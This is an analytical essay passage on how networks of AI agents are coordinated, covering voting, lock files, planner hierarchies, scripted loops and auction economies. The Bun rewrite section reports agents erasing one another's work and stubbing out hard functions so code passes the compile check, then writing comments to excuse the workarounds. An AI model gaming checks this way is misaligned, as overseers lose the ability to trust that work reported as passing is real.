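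The first outside users were less impressed. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reactions in an update the day after the launch. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, called Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and he found the results acceptable but not as good as Fable's. Another user used up a five-hour quota on one prompt, found the result "notably worse than GPT 5.5", and then went through seven or eight rounds of corrections. If that result is typical, Fugu Ultra has a serious problem, because GPT-5.5 is one of its workers and would have done better alone.

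These are anecdotes about a first version, and neither user ran a controlled comparison. But they tried a kind of work that most of Sakana's benchmarks leave out. Someone building a game changes the request as the work goes on and judges the result by eye, whereas a benchmark task has one result that a program can check. A workflow that runs several frontier models in sequence is slow for this kind of work, and every correction may start another run.

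Sakana has since released Fugu Ultra v1.1. According to The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*, the company reports gains of up to 7.9 points and says the new version beats Fable 5 on most benchmarks, still without Fable in the pool. Nobody had independently verified Sakana's figures when the article appeared. If they hold up, a group of models can outperform a stronger model outside the group, at least on tasks with checkable answers, which would be good evidence that a network can add capability.

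## Coordination by fixed rules: a million-step puzzle and three coding projects

All of Sakana's orchestrators had to learn which worker suits which question. A fixed program doesn't learn, and it contains no knowledge of the subject of the work. If agents directed by such a program can do something none of them could do alone, then either coordination takes little understanding or the understanding is in another part of the system.

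Four projects from 2025 and 2026 used fixed rules to coordinate their agents, or tried to. In one, a program took a small model through a puzzle of more than a million moves. In the others, many copies of much stronger models built a C compiler, a web browser and a new version of a popular programming tool.

### A puzzle cut into single moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading language models can usually write out the solution for five or six disks. With more disks, they almost always make a mistake.

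Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. It asks for one move at a time:

1. A program writes a prompt that contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. A model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program throws the reply away if it is too long or has the wrong format.
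4. It repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other.
5. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

Meyerson and colleagues treat one small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, as a new agent for every move. The orchestrator is a loop that counts votes and copies text.

### Why voting works so well

Suppose the model gives the right answer for a move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting because all the wrong votes go to one answer.

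Take any series of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains n wrong votes, it must contain n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The result is a series that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(n+k) × p^n. The first series is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every series has exactly one such partner, so the same ratio holds overall:

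P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (p / (1 − p))^k.

One of them wins eventually, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

The chance of a perfect run is this number multiplied by itself once for every move, if errors on different moves are independent. For a model that gets 99% of moves right, the 20-disk puzzle comes out like this:

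| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 raises the chance of success from one in three to near certainty, while the average number of votes per move, about k / (2p − 1), rises only from 3.1 to 4.1. Longer tasks also need little extra voting. A 30-disk puzzle is about a thousand times as long as the 20-disk one, but k = 6 would be enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run, compared with k = 4 for 20 disks.

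If the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the same formula gives a vote with k = 3 a 23% chance of picking the right answer, and a vote with k = 10 a chance of less than 2%. Voting makes a model more consistent, so it helps only if the most common answer is correct. That must be true for every move, since one move that the model usually gets wrong would probably ruin the whole run.

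The vote nearly went wrong at move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some replies read one list backwards. They treated disk 14 as the top disk on its peg and moved disk 13 onto it, although ten smaller disks were in the way. The votes for this mistake were split between two answers, because the replies put disk 13 in different places in the list. The right answer won, and its lead grew when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples.

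Errors like this one are correlated, but the formula assumes they are independent. Discarding suspicious replies helps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the rules allow one, and went back and forth until it ran out of space. An earlier version of the program tried to repair replies with the wrong format. Discarding them worked better, because replies with the wrong format often contain faulty reasoning too.

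### Choosing a cheap model

Meyerson and colleagues compared several models on random samples of moves before the full run. The open models ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Kimi K2, with a trillion. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, and gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest proprietary model per token. But gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models, by thousands of dollars, because it was cheap and accurate enough for k = 3. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

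A model's price matters more here than a small gain in accuracy. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens. As a rough estimate, three replies of that length for every move add up to 805 million tokens. At the prices Meyerson and colleagues list, that would cost about $160 from GPT-OSS-20B and $2,400 from Kimi K2. Even a model that never made a mistake would need one reply per move, so using fewer votes can't offset a price difference this large.

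This result is striking support for the objection. The orchestrator has no intelligence and the workers are small, yet together they complete a task at which much stronger models fail.

### What people did beforehand

Much of that impression goes away when you read the prompt, which tells every agent how to solve the puzzle:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
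- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

This strategy works for any even number of disks. It leaves nothing to plan, so a few lines of ordinary code could play the whole game without an error. Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They chose the puzzle to measure execution, the ability to follow a plan, separately from the ability to find one, which they call insight. People supplied the strategy in the experiment, but a model could probably have done so too, since they say models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one.

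People also decided that each step should be one move. They wrote the program that rejects a position unless it contains each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, a check that only makes sense for this puzzle. They could measure p and choose k because they knew the correct answer to every move, but for most work worth doing, nobody has the answers in advance.

The comparison with single models is also a little unfair, because Meyerson and colleagues gave the models no tools. The comparison in the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues describe has the same problem. A single model with a code interpreter could run the strategy as a program, so the comparison only shows that the network does better than a model without one.

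The puzzle also differs from most real tasks in that the next move depends only on the last move and the current position, so each agent can ignore the other million steps. Fodor argued that when you form a belief, you can't know in advance which of your other beliefs you can safely ignore.

### Getting models to do the splitting

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to automate the decomposition. One group of agents proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the answers, and other agents vote on the proposals. The system splits each part in the same way until it reaches a fixed depth or finds nothing left to split, then solves the smallest parts directly, again with voting. This procedure is not specific to any subject. It is the closest thing so far to a universal procedure, which would undermine the objection's first premise, that something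 must plan the work afresh in every domain.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the system on multiplication, with gpt-4.1-mini in every role. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but the standard school method for splitting a multiplication must have appeared many times in the model's training data. The planner is a generalist that has already learned the method, and voting makes it more reliable. The researchers expect more open-ended planning to be harder, because two good plans rarely match word for word and some uncertainty may remain no matter how many votes the system collects.

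Later theory has generalised MAKER's method of checking steps more than its method of splitting tasks. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites MAKER as an example of a broader principle, that networks become reliable when they break a task into small claims and verify each claim in more than one way. Its mathematics covers components that can soundly certify a small piece of the work, but not debates between models, whose messages are "sometimes confidently wrong". Sakana's Conductor and NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B learn to split new tasks, but into a few large steps that still need a strong worker, not the tiny steps that MAKER needs.

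### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

Rules can also coordinate workers that do their own planning. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment he had run at Anthropic. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, to write a compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no orchestrator and could not send each other messages.

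The agents shared a repository, a store of files that tracks every change, and each worked on its own copy. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a common folder, which served as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository accepted the first claim and the other agent had to choose again. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the lock. A program then started a new session with an empty memory, and the new agent read the notes left by earlier ones. Carlini prompted the agents to break the problem into small pieces and work out what to do next. They usually picked the next problem that seemed most obvious.

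After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its assembler and linker still had bugs. The programs it produces also run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

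Settling who did what with lock files required no understanding, but the rest of the coordination did. Each agent had to decide what the compiler needed next, resolve frequent conflicts with other agents' changes, and diagnose bugs. Earlier models couldn't do this well enough. Carlini had given the same project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big project. If the set-up stayed roughly the same, the difference in results came from the workers.

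Carlini says most of his own effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He writes that the tests have to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". The tests also supplied much of the plan, because a suite with hundreds of failing tests is a list of hundreds of small, separate tasks, and a passing test shows that its task is done.

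InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a team of agents that got stuck at one point and needed human help. Compiling Linux is one enormous task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, which made sixteen agents no better than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If Linux then failed to work, the fault had to be in the files compiled by the new compiler, and an agent could narrow it down further. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

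A person came up with this clever plan. None of the 16 frontier generalists made the change that would have let them divide the work. They might have lacked the idea, but each agent also saw only its own session, where fixing the next bug was sensible, and nobody had the job of noticing that the team as a whole was wasting its time.

Chris Lattner, who has led the development of several widely used compilers, later reviewed the code. According to the summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation. Carlini's experience fits that view.

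### Cursor gives up on locks

A month earlier, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had reported a worse experience with locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes projects that ran for weeks with up to hundreds of agents at a time. His team first thought planning ahead would be too rigid, so they started with a flat group in which every agent did everything. According to ZenML, which keeps a database of such projects, this failed because the locks became a bottleneck and the agents avoided risk.

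Cursor replaced the flat team with three roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers pick up tasks and finish them without coordinating with each other or thinking about the wider project. At the end of each cycle a judge decides whether to continue, and any new cycle starts fresh.

With this design, the agents spent close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* also lists an Excel clone of 1.6 million lines, a Windows 7 emulator of 1.2 million, and a framework migration in Cursor's own code that took over three weeks. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens in total, hundreds of times as many as the about 2 billion used by Carlini's.

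But lines of code are a poor measure of success. In *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, the pseudonymous critic embedding-shape argues that Cursor implied that its agents had succeeded but didn't give enough evidence. Carlini's compiler is much easier to judge because it has a pass rate on tests that other people wrote. Cursor's change of design is still informative, because the company would have had good reason to keep the simpler version if it had worked.

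The new design ran into further trouble with synchronisation and with managing resources as the system grew to thousands of agents, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post. In the final version, a root planner hands out areas to sub-planners. The root planner is an orchestrator, although it shares the planning with many others.

### Why locks worked for one project and not the other

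The size of the team could be a cause. If each agent needs sole use of a shared resource for a tenth of its working time, at most ten agents can be busy at once, however many you add. But Cursor's flat team may have been much smaller than the hundreds of agents it ran later, so size may not explain much. The models were also different. Cursor found that the choice of model matters a lot in very long tasks, and it preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because it was better at following instructions and staying focused.

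The tests are probably more important than the locks. A lock stops two agents from doing the same task, but it doesn't create good tasks or make an agent take the hard ones. Carlini's agents could mostly rely on failing tests for that. An agent that has to invent its next task in a huge project can always find a small, safe improvement, and Cursor's agents apparently did this.

Carlini's flat team also failed at the one point where its work did not come in separate pieces, so the two projects are more alike than they seem. In both, locks were no longer enough once the work had to be divided. Carlini divided it himself by changing the test, and Cursor had planners do it.

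In Google's comparison, teams without an orchestrator did about as well as teams with one, but these were teams of three agents working on short tasks. In a team that small, each agent can read everything the others write. That isn't possible with hundreds of agents, so none of them will look at the project as a whole unless one is given that job.

### Fifty scripts and an existing program

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the crashes caused by memory mistakes. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how up to 64 copies of Claude translated all of Bun in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which owns Bun.

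Sumner directed the agents with about 50 scripts, each a loop that took the next item from a list and sent it through the same stages. For translation, the items were Bun's 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, because Sumner thinks an agent is biased toward getting its own code accepted.

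A second set of loops worked through about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, and a third worked through failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The code eventually passed the whole suite of over a million checks on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

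Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found the new version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

No agent planned the whole project while it ran, but a lot of planning happened beforehand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* begins its account of Sumner's method with this preparation. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Another script had agents work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner read the results himself and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

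He also made the two decisions that everything else depended on, which were to translate all the files at once and to keep the structure of the old program, so that each new file would match an old one. Keeping the structure meant that he didn't have to work out how to divide the task. Over the years, Bun's developers had already divided it into files that fit together, and the old code defined what each new file should do. Unlike Carlini's agents, which had to design a compiler, Bun's agents worked from a finished design.

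The scripts still needed a supervisor. Two minutes into the first large run, agents began using commands that hid or erased one another's work, and Sumner had Claude add a rule against them. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, which compiled and so passed the automatic check. Sumner noticed that the agents had started writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and changed the loops when something went wrong.

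Claude wrote and edited the scripts that directed the agents, and Sumner told it what the scripts should achieve and what was going wrong, so the competence behind the rules came from both of them. A more capable model might need fewer of his corrections, but the post doesn't show how the project would have gone without him.

The tests also had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but the compiler removes the matching Rust check from the version that users get. In one place the check also did necessary work, which was lost with it. Elsewhere, an agent left a temporary number in the code that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a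 limit that real projects reached but no test did.

### Where the understanding went

None of these systems got by without competent coordination, but they put the competence in different places:

| Function | MAKER | C compiler | Cursor's final design | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | People, in the prompt | Each agent, guided by Carlini's tests | Planners and sub-planners | Sumner and Claude, using the old program's structure |
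| Routing | The program | Agents, with lock files | Workers pick up tasks | The scripts |
| Integration | The program copies the position | Each agent merges its own changes | Workers add to one shared version | Agents, guided by the compiler's errors |
| Checking | Votes and format rules | Test suites and GCC | The judge, between cycles | Reviewing agents, the compiler and the tests |

Fixed rules reduce the need for understanding most in routing, because the workers are interchangeable. Any copy of Claude can take any task in the folder, so it hardly matters which one claims it first. In a network of specialists, a lock file would let the chemistry agent claim a legal task. Each agent would have to recognise which tasks suit it, as the modules do in Barrett's enzyme model, or the designer would have to label every task. Prices are another rule that might match tasks to agents.

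Rules can replace a competent checker when somebody has built a good test, and people wrote most of the tests that mattered here. GCC and Bun's test suite reflect years of judgement about correct behaviour. Where no such test exists, as with legal opinions, voting wouldn't make up for the lack of one, because agents that share a misconception will vote for it.

The rules needed little planning because the work mostly came in pieces already, such as moves, failing tests or files. When it didn't, a person or a frontier model had to split it. The orchestrator therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the network, since here it was only a loop. But the three coding projects don't count as patchwork AGI, because every worker was a frontier generalist. MAKER's workers had much narrower jobs, but they were also copies of a general model. No one ran a single agent on the same budget as the coding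 teams, so the teams may have added only speed.

Each set of rules also served only one project. Carlini's tests, for example, are useless for translating Bun. A network run by fixed rules could become general only if something kept writing good rules for new kinds of work. Drexler would call that service development, and he equates the ability to automate it with general intelligence. In the Bun project, Claude Fable 5 did much of this work under Sumner's direction. The component that needs broad understanding can be absent while the rules are running, but someone has to bring it back whenever the task changes or, as Sumner found, the rules go wrong.

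## Coordination by markets: from contract nets to AI agent marketplaces

Prices might match tasks to agents where lock files can't, because an agent that expects to do a job well can afford to outbid the others. This idea comes from a much older argument about how economies work, and Tomašev and colleagues also base their proposed agent markets on it.

### Prices and knowledge that nobody holds

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central authority can't plan an economy well because the knowledge it would need "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". Much of that knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change daily and are lost when turned into statistics, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people who know them. But those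 people also need to know something about the rest of the economy.

In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it. Either way tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so a factory owner has a reason to use less of it without needing to know which happened. Demand for substitutes then rises, and the people who use those adjust too. Thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone surveying the whole field.

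This is a reply to the objection's third premise, that one component must understand every domain. Miners, tin users and the makers of substitutes each understand their own trade, and prices coordinate their decisions. If agents could coordinate through prices in the same way, a network would need no orchestrator with a view of the whole.

However, Hayek's argument is narrower than it seems. He concedes that a well-chosen group of experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose the experts. A frontier model's advantage over weaker workers is largely general knowledge of this kind. It lacks local knowledge, such as the contents of a file that only one worker has opened. Software agents can also share local knowledge more easily than people can. A shipper can't send a ministry everything he has noticed in twenty years, but an agent can forward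 its complete transcript if the recipient has enough context left.

A more serious limit is that prices allocate goods and tasks that someone has already defined. Someone planning a chemical plant can use the prices of reactors and pumps to compare the cost of two designs, but has to come up with the designs first. A market does reward people who find a good way to divide up a job, since they can sell the finished product for more than the parts cost them, but someone still has to work out the division.

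In real economies, much of this work happens inside firms. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) proposed calling modern economies "organizational economies" instead of market economies. He was arguing with later economists who explained firms by contracts and incentives, but his point also applies to Hayek. Simon imagines a visitor from Mars whose telescope reveals social structures (quoted in Jason Collins, *The importance of firms*). Firms appear as green areas, market transactions as red lines between them, and authority as pale blue lines inside them. Most of what the visitor sees is green, in capitalist and communist countries alike, because almost everyone is an employee. Inside the green areas, managers usually decide who does what.

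Simon's picture supports only part of the objection. It suggests that people who define tasks and combine results usually have some authority over those who carry them out. But no manager plans the whole economy. Prices coordinate a great many planners, each with a limited field. An agent network could likewise consist of specialist orchestrators that trade with one another, though a project that crosses their fields would still need somebody to work out what to buy from each.

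### The Contract Net: bidding without prices

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, turned bidding for tasks into a set of messages that computers could exchange. Reid Smith worked at a Canadian defence research establishment, and his main example is a network that tracks vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers have sensors but little processing power, while others can process signals but have no sensors. They find each other in four steps:

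1. A computer with a task to hand out, the manager, sends an announcement. It briefly describes the task, lists what a bidder must have, specifies what a bid should contain and sets a deadline.
2. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on a task that suits them.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract to one or more bidders.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also send interim reports, and the manager can cancel the contract.

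In Smith's example, computer 25 announces that it needs signals from a certain area and that bids must give the bidder's position and sensors. Computer 42 offers three sensors and gets a contract for two of them. Both sides choose whom to work with: a sensor computer selects the nearest manager to avoid communication problems, while the manager selects bidders for a good spread of locations and sensor types.

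No computer is permanently in charge. A contractor can split its task, announce the parts and become the manager of those, so orchestration is a role that any of them can take on for a while. This removes the single orchestrator, but the system still needs competence at several points:

| Step | What it takes | Who supplied it in Smith's system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the announcement | Knowing what the task consists of and what a contractor needs | The user, for each type of task |
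| Judging one's own ability | Knowing whether one can do the task | The list of requirements, and the user's rules for bidding |
| Comparing bids | Knowing which differences between bidders matter | The user's rules for ranking bids |
| Combining results | Knowing how the reports fit together | The user's procedures for handling reports |

Smith admits that the protocol specifies only what type of information goes into each message, and that filling in the content for a new domain is "the difficult task of the user". His simulator has some defaults that can be used in any domain, such as awarding a contract to the bidder that needs the least additional information, but that rule would be unsuitable for some decisions, such as choosing a lawyer.

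A bid in the Contract Net describes what the bidder can offer rather than naming a price. Smith doubted that a single number could even rank tasks by priority, because computers may disagree about what is important and importance may have several dimensions. Descriptions carry more information than prices, but the manager has to understand them. To choose between two lists of sensors, it needs to know what the sensors are for. It could choose the lower of two prices without knowing this, but might then get the wrong type of sensor.

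If nobody bids, the protocol lets the manager ask the other agents to report immediately whether they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. If they are all ineligible, the manager may relax its requirements, but to do that sensibly it needs information about which requirements the task can do without. Smith thought the protocol worked best for problems that split into fairly independent parts, and Carlini's lock files worked well under the same condition.

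### When bidders misjudge themselves

In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) leave each agent to work out whether it is capable of a task before bidding on it. A computer can easily tell whether it has a sensor, but it's much harder for a language model to tell whether it can draft a sound contract.

Suppose that worker A succeeds at 60% of one kind of task but claims 90%, while worker B succeeds at 80% and claims 80%. A manager that believes both claims will always choose A, so the network will succeed at 60% of these tasks instead of 80%. Adding more bidders may make things worse, because the highest claim is then more likely to come from a worker that overrates itself.

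Payments can correct this. Suppose a successful task pays 10, a failed one pays nothing, and the winner has to pay its bid in advance. A expects to earn 9 per task and is willing to bid almost that much. It actually earns 6 on average, so at a bid of 9 it loses

9 − 0.6 × 10 = 3

per task. If it started with 30, it will be broke after about ten tasks, and B will take over with a bid of up to 8. Nobody had to examine A's abilities. But somebody had to recognise whether each task had succeeded, and there had to be enough similar tasks for A to lose its money.

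### The Hayek machine

The computer scientist Eric Baum built an economy on this principle in the 1990s and named it after Hayek. The title of his first paper on it, Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, gives a fair idea of how little he expected from each agent. In a later version, which Baum and Durdanovic (2000) describe in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, the agents are small computer programs that begin as random code. They take turns to control the world, and each turn goes to the winner of an auction:

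1. Every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the current situation and estimates how valuable the resulting situation would be.
2. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions and collects any reward.
4. The next auction begins, and the winner of that one will pay it in turn.

Agents that become rich enough produce mutated copies of themselves. Agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

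Suppose the task is to build a tower of coloured blocks that matches a model, with a reward of 10 for a finished tower and nothing for an unfinished one. One agent clears away wrong blocks, another stacks the right ones, and a third declares the tower finished. Ignoring some small taxes and fees, the payments might be:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 2 | 5, from the stacker | 3 |
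| Stacker | 5 | 9, from the closer | 4 |
| Closer | 9 | 10, as the reward | 1 |

Only the closer receives the reward, but all three make a profit. The cleaner's 2 leaves the system because no one acted before it. If the bids are b₁, b₂ and b₃ and the reward is R, the total profit is

(b₂ − b₁) + (b₃ − b₂) + (R − b₃) = R − b₁,

here 10 − 2 = 8. Payments between agents cancel out, so as a group they can only gain by getting more money out of the world.

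Suppose a different stacker wins the second auction and puts a red block where a blue one belongs. The tower needs clearing again, and a cleaner wins the next auction with a bid of only 2. The stacker paid 5 and receives that 2, so it loses 3. If it keeps making this mistake, it will go broke, even if it has no information about what the finished tower should look like or whether anyone will declare it finished.

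The method depends on strict rules about money and ownership. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic chose the winner by a lottery in which higher bids had better odds, so an agent could no longer keep control by outbidding everyone else. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks. When bugs let agents create money, the agents did so and stopped cooperating on the problem. When taxes were too high, the economy collapsed, leaving agents that were essentially random.

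### What the economy learned to do

The full blocks problem has three stacks to work with and a fourth that serves as the model. The machine can move one block at a time and has to copy the model onto a particular stack. That often means moving other blocks out of the way first, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Baum and Durdanovic started with tiny problems and presented larger ones as the economy improved. These are the heights of the towers that different methods learned to build:

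| Method | Height of tower |
|---|---|
| Economy with a built-in count of correct blocks | 100 almost always, 200 almost 90% of the time in the best run |
| Economy without the count | About 50 |
| Neural network with the count, on an easier version | About 8 |
| Neural network without the count, on an easier version | 4 |
| Genetic programming, which evolves a single program | 4 or 5 |

In the large problems, hundreds of agents acted one after another, in a different order each time. They had developed into cleaners, stackers and closers like those in the example. With the built-in count, each agent's bid came to roughly

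bid = A × (number of correct blocks) + B,

where A and B differed from agent to agent. At the start few blocks are correct, so most bids are low, and a cleaner wins because it has a positive B. Once the wrong blocks are gone, hundreds of stackers each try out a different sequence of moves in simulation, and the one that would add the most correct blocks bids highest. When the tower is complete, most other actions would spoil it, so a closer wins.

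Nobody programmed this division of labour, and no component planned or understood the whole job. The Hayek machine is therefore the strongest case so far of non-general agents working out for themselves how to divide a task. MAKER's agents, by contrast, received their strategy in the prompt, and the agents that later split multiplication problems were copies of a general language model.

Baum and Durdanovic helped a good deal by choosing the programs' basic instructions, the order of the training problems and the reward. The count of correct blocks was also a large hint, since a reliable measure of progress is a good part of a plan. But the economy reached about 50 blocks without that count, by evolving a rough one. When the researchers added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, the economy consistently found the exact formula. But computing it was slow, and after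 a week this version could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

The auction also avoids the problem of self-assessment, because every agent tries its moves in an exact simulation before it bids and has to judge only the result. Few real markets could offer this. An agent bidding to write a legal opinion, for example, can't first find out how the court would receive it.

### Why the result was not general

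The economy sometimes failed to solve a blocks problem when the next block it needed lay under five or ten others. An earlier version had solved problems of any size, but it needed to be given simple features in advance and rewards for partial progress (Baum 1999, *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*). A later version with a more powerful programming language also learned to solve every blocks problem.

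Other puzzles were harder. On a version of Rubik's cube that rewarded getting the small cubes right in a fixed order, the economy learned to place about ten and then stopped improving. As a cube nears completion, making progress without undoing earlier work takes longer and longer sequences of moves, which random mutation rarely finds. On Rush Hour, where you slide cars around to free one of them, the economy solved 15 of the 40 commercial problems across all runs, and at most nine at once.

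In one Rush Hour solution, three agents in turn paid 6.7, 7.4 and 9.2 for control, and a fourth paid 13.7 and collected a reward of 13. The rising bids mean that the agents could detect progress toward the solution. The fourth agent slightly overestimated the reward and lost 0.7, though it made money on other problems.

Each of these economies could solve problems of different sizes, but only in the one domain its instructions were designed for. An economy that can stack blocks has no instruction for turning the face of a Rubik's cube, and Baum and Durdanovic left the transfer of knowledge between domains for future work. Their result refutes the idea that only a general planner can find a decomposition, but it doesn't show that narrow agents can find decompositions in every domain, which patchwork AGI would require.

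Baum and Durdanovic tried something close to Drexler's service development by letting some agents earn money by creating other agents. After a week, this economy did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the agents designed by these creators with random mutations. But the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler one.

### Language models in an auction

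*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether the current situation calls for it and another that tells it what to do. Among the agents that decide they are needed, the highest bidder acts, pays the previous winner and collects any reward. Rich agents produce variants of their prompts, and new agents with prompts meant to correct what went wrong replace bankrupt ones.

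The system assigns each agent a fixed bid when it joins, without estimating its ability. It sets the bid slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction the newcomer can enter, so that every newcomer wins once and has to prove itself. Bids therefore tend to climb, until an agent can survive only by leaving the task in a better state than its competitors would. An agent judges its own suitability only when it answers yes or no to the first prompt, and the overall scores don't separate good judgement at that point from good work afterwards.

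Qi and colleagues deliberately limited what each agent could do. In mathematics, agents could write only about 128 tokens at a time, and in financial research each had one of four tools. The paper compares these economies with a single agent that had no such limits. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Economy before training | Economy after training | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
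| MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| MATH, with Gemma-2-9B | 4.2 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| Finance-Agent-Bench | 45.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The 57.0% in the first row appears to be the best run, since the paper elsewhere gives the system's average on MATH as 43.9% and its best as 57.0%. The average is 8 points below the score that the model's developers report for the model alone. Much of the improvement from 15.9% therefore recovers accuracy the model lost because the researchers had restricted it to short replies.

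The financial result is more interesting, because the agents there depended on each other. Even before training, agents with one tool each did as well as a single agent with all four. Training added 15 points, but every reported score is a multiple of 5, so the test may have had only 20 questions, in which case the improvement would be three questions. Like Agent A in the DeepMind example, the agents also lacked only tools, not knowledge.

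On a chip-design task, the economy reduced the product of energy use and running time to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model. It cut the cost of a data-transfer program to an average of 673, compared with 930 for a method that evolves programs with a single coding agent. On open-ended science questions, it averaged 8.5%, compared with 1.8% for another method in which agents improve themselves.

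An auction can therefore decide which language-model agent acts next, without an orchestrator, and the resulting sequence can do useful work. But this is weaker evidence about decomposition than Baum's random programs. Qi and colleagues chose the mathematics economy's starting roles of planner, executor and verifier. The agents also all run on the same general model, despite their narrow prompts, and that model can recognise what stage the work has reached and what it needs next.

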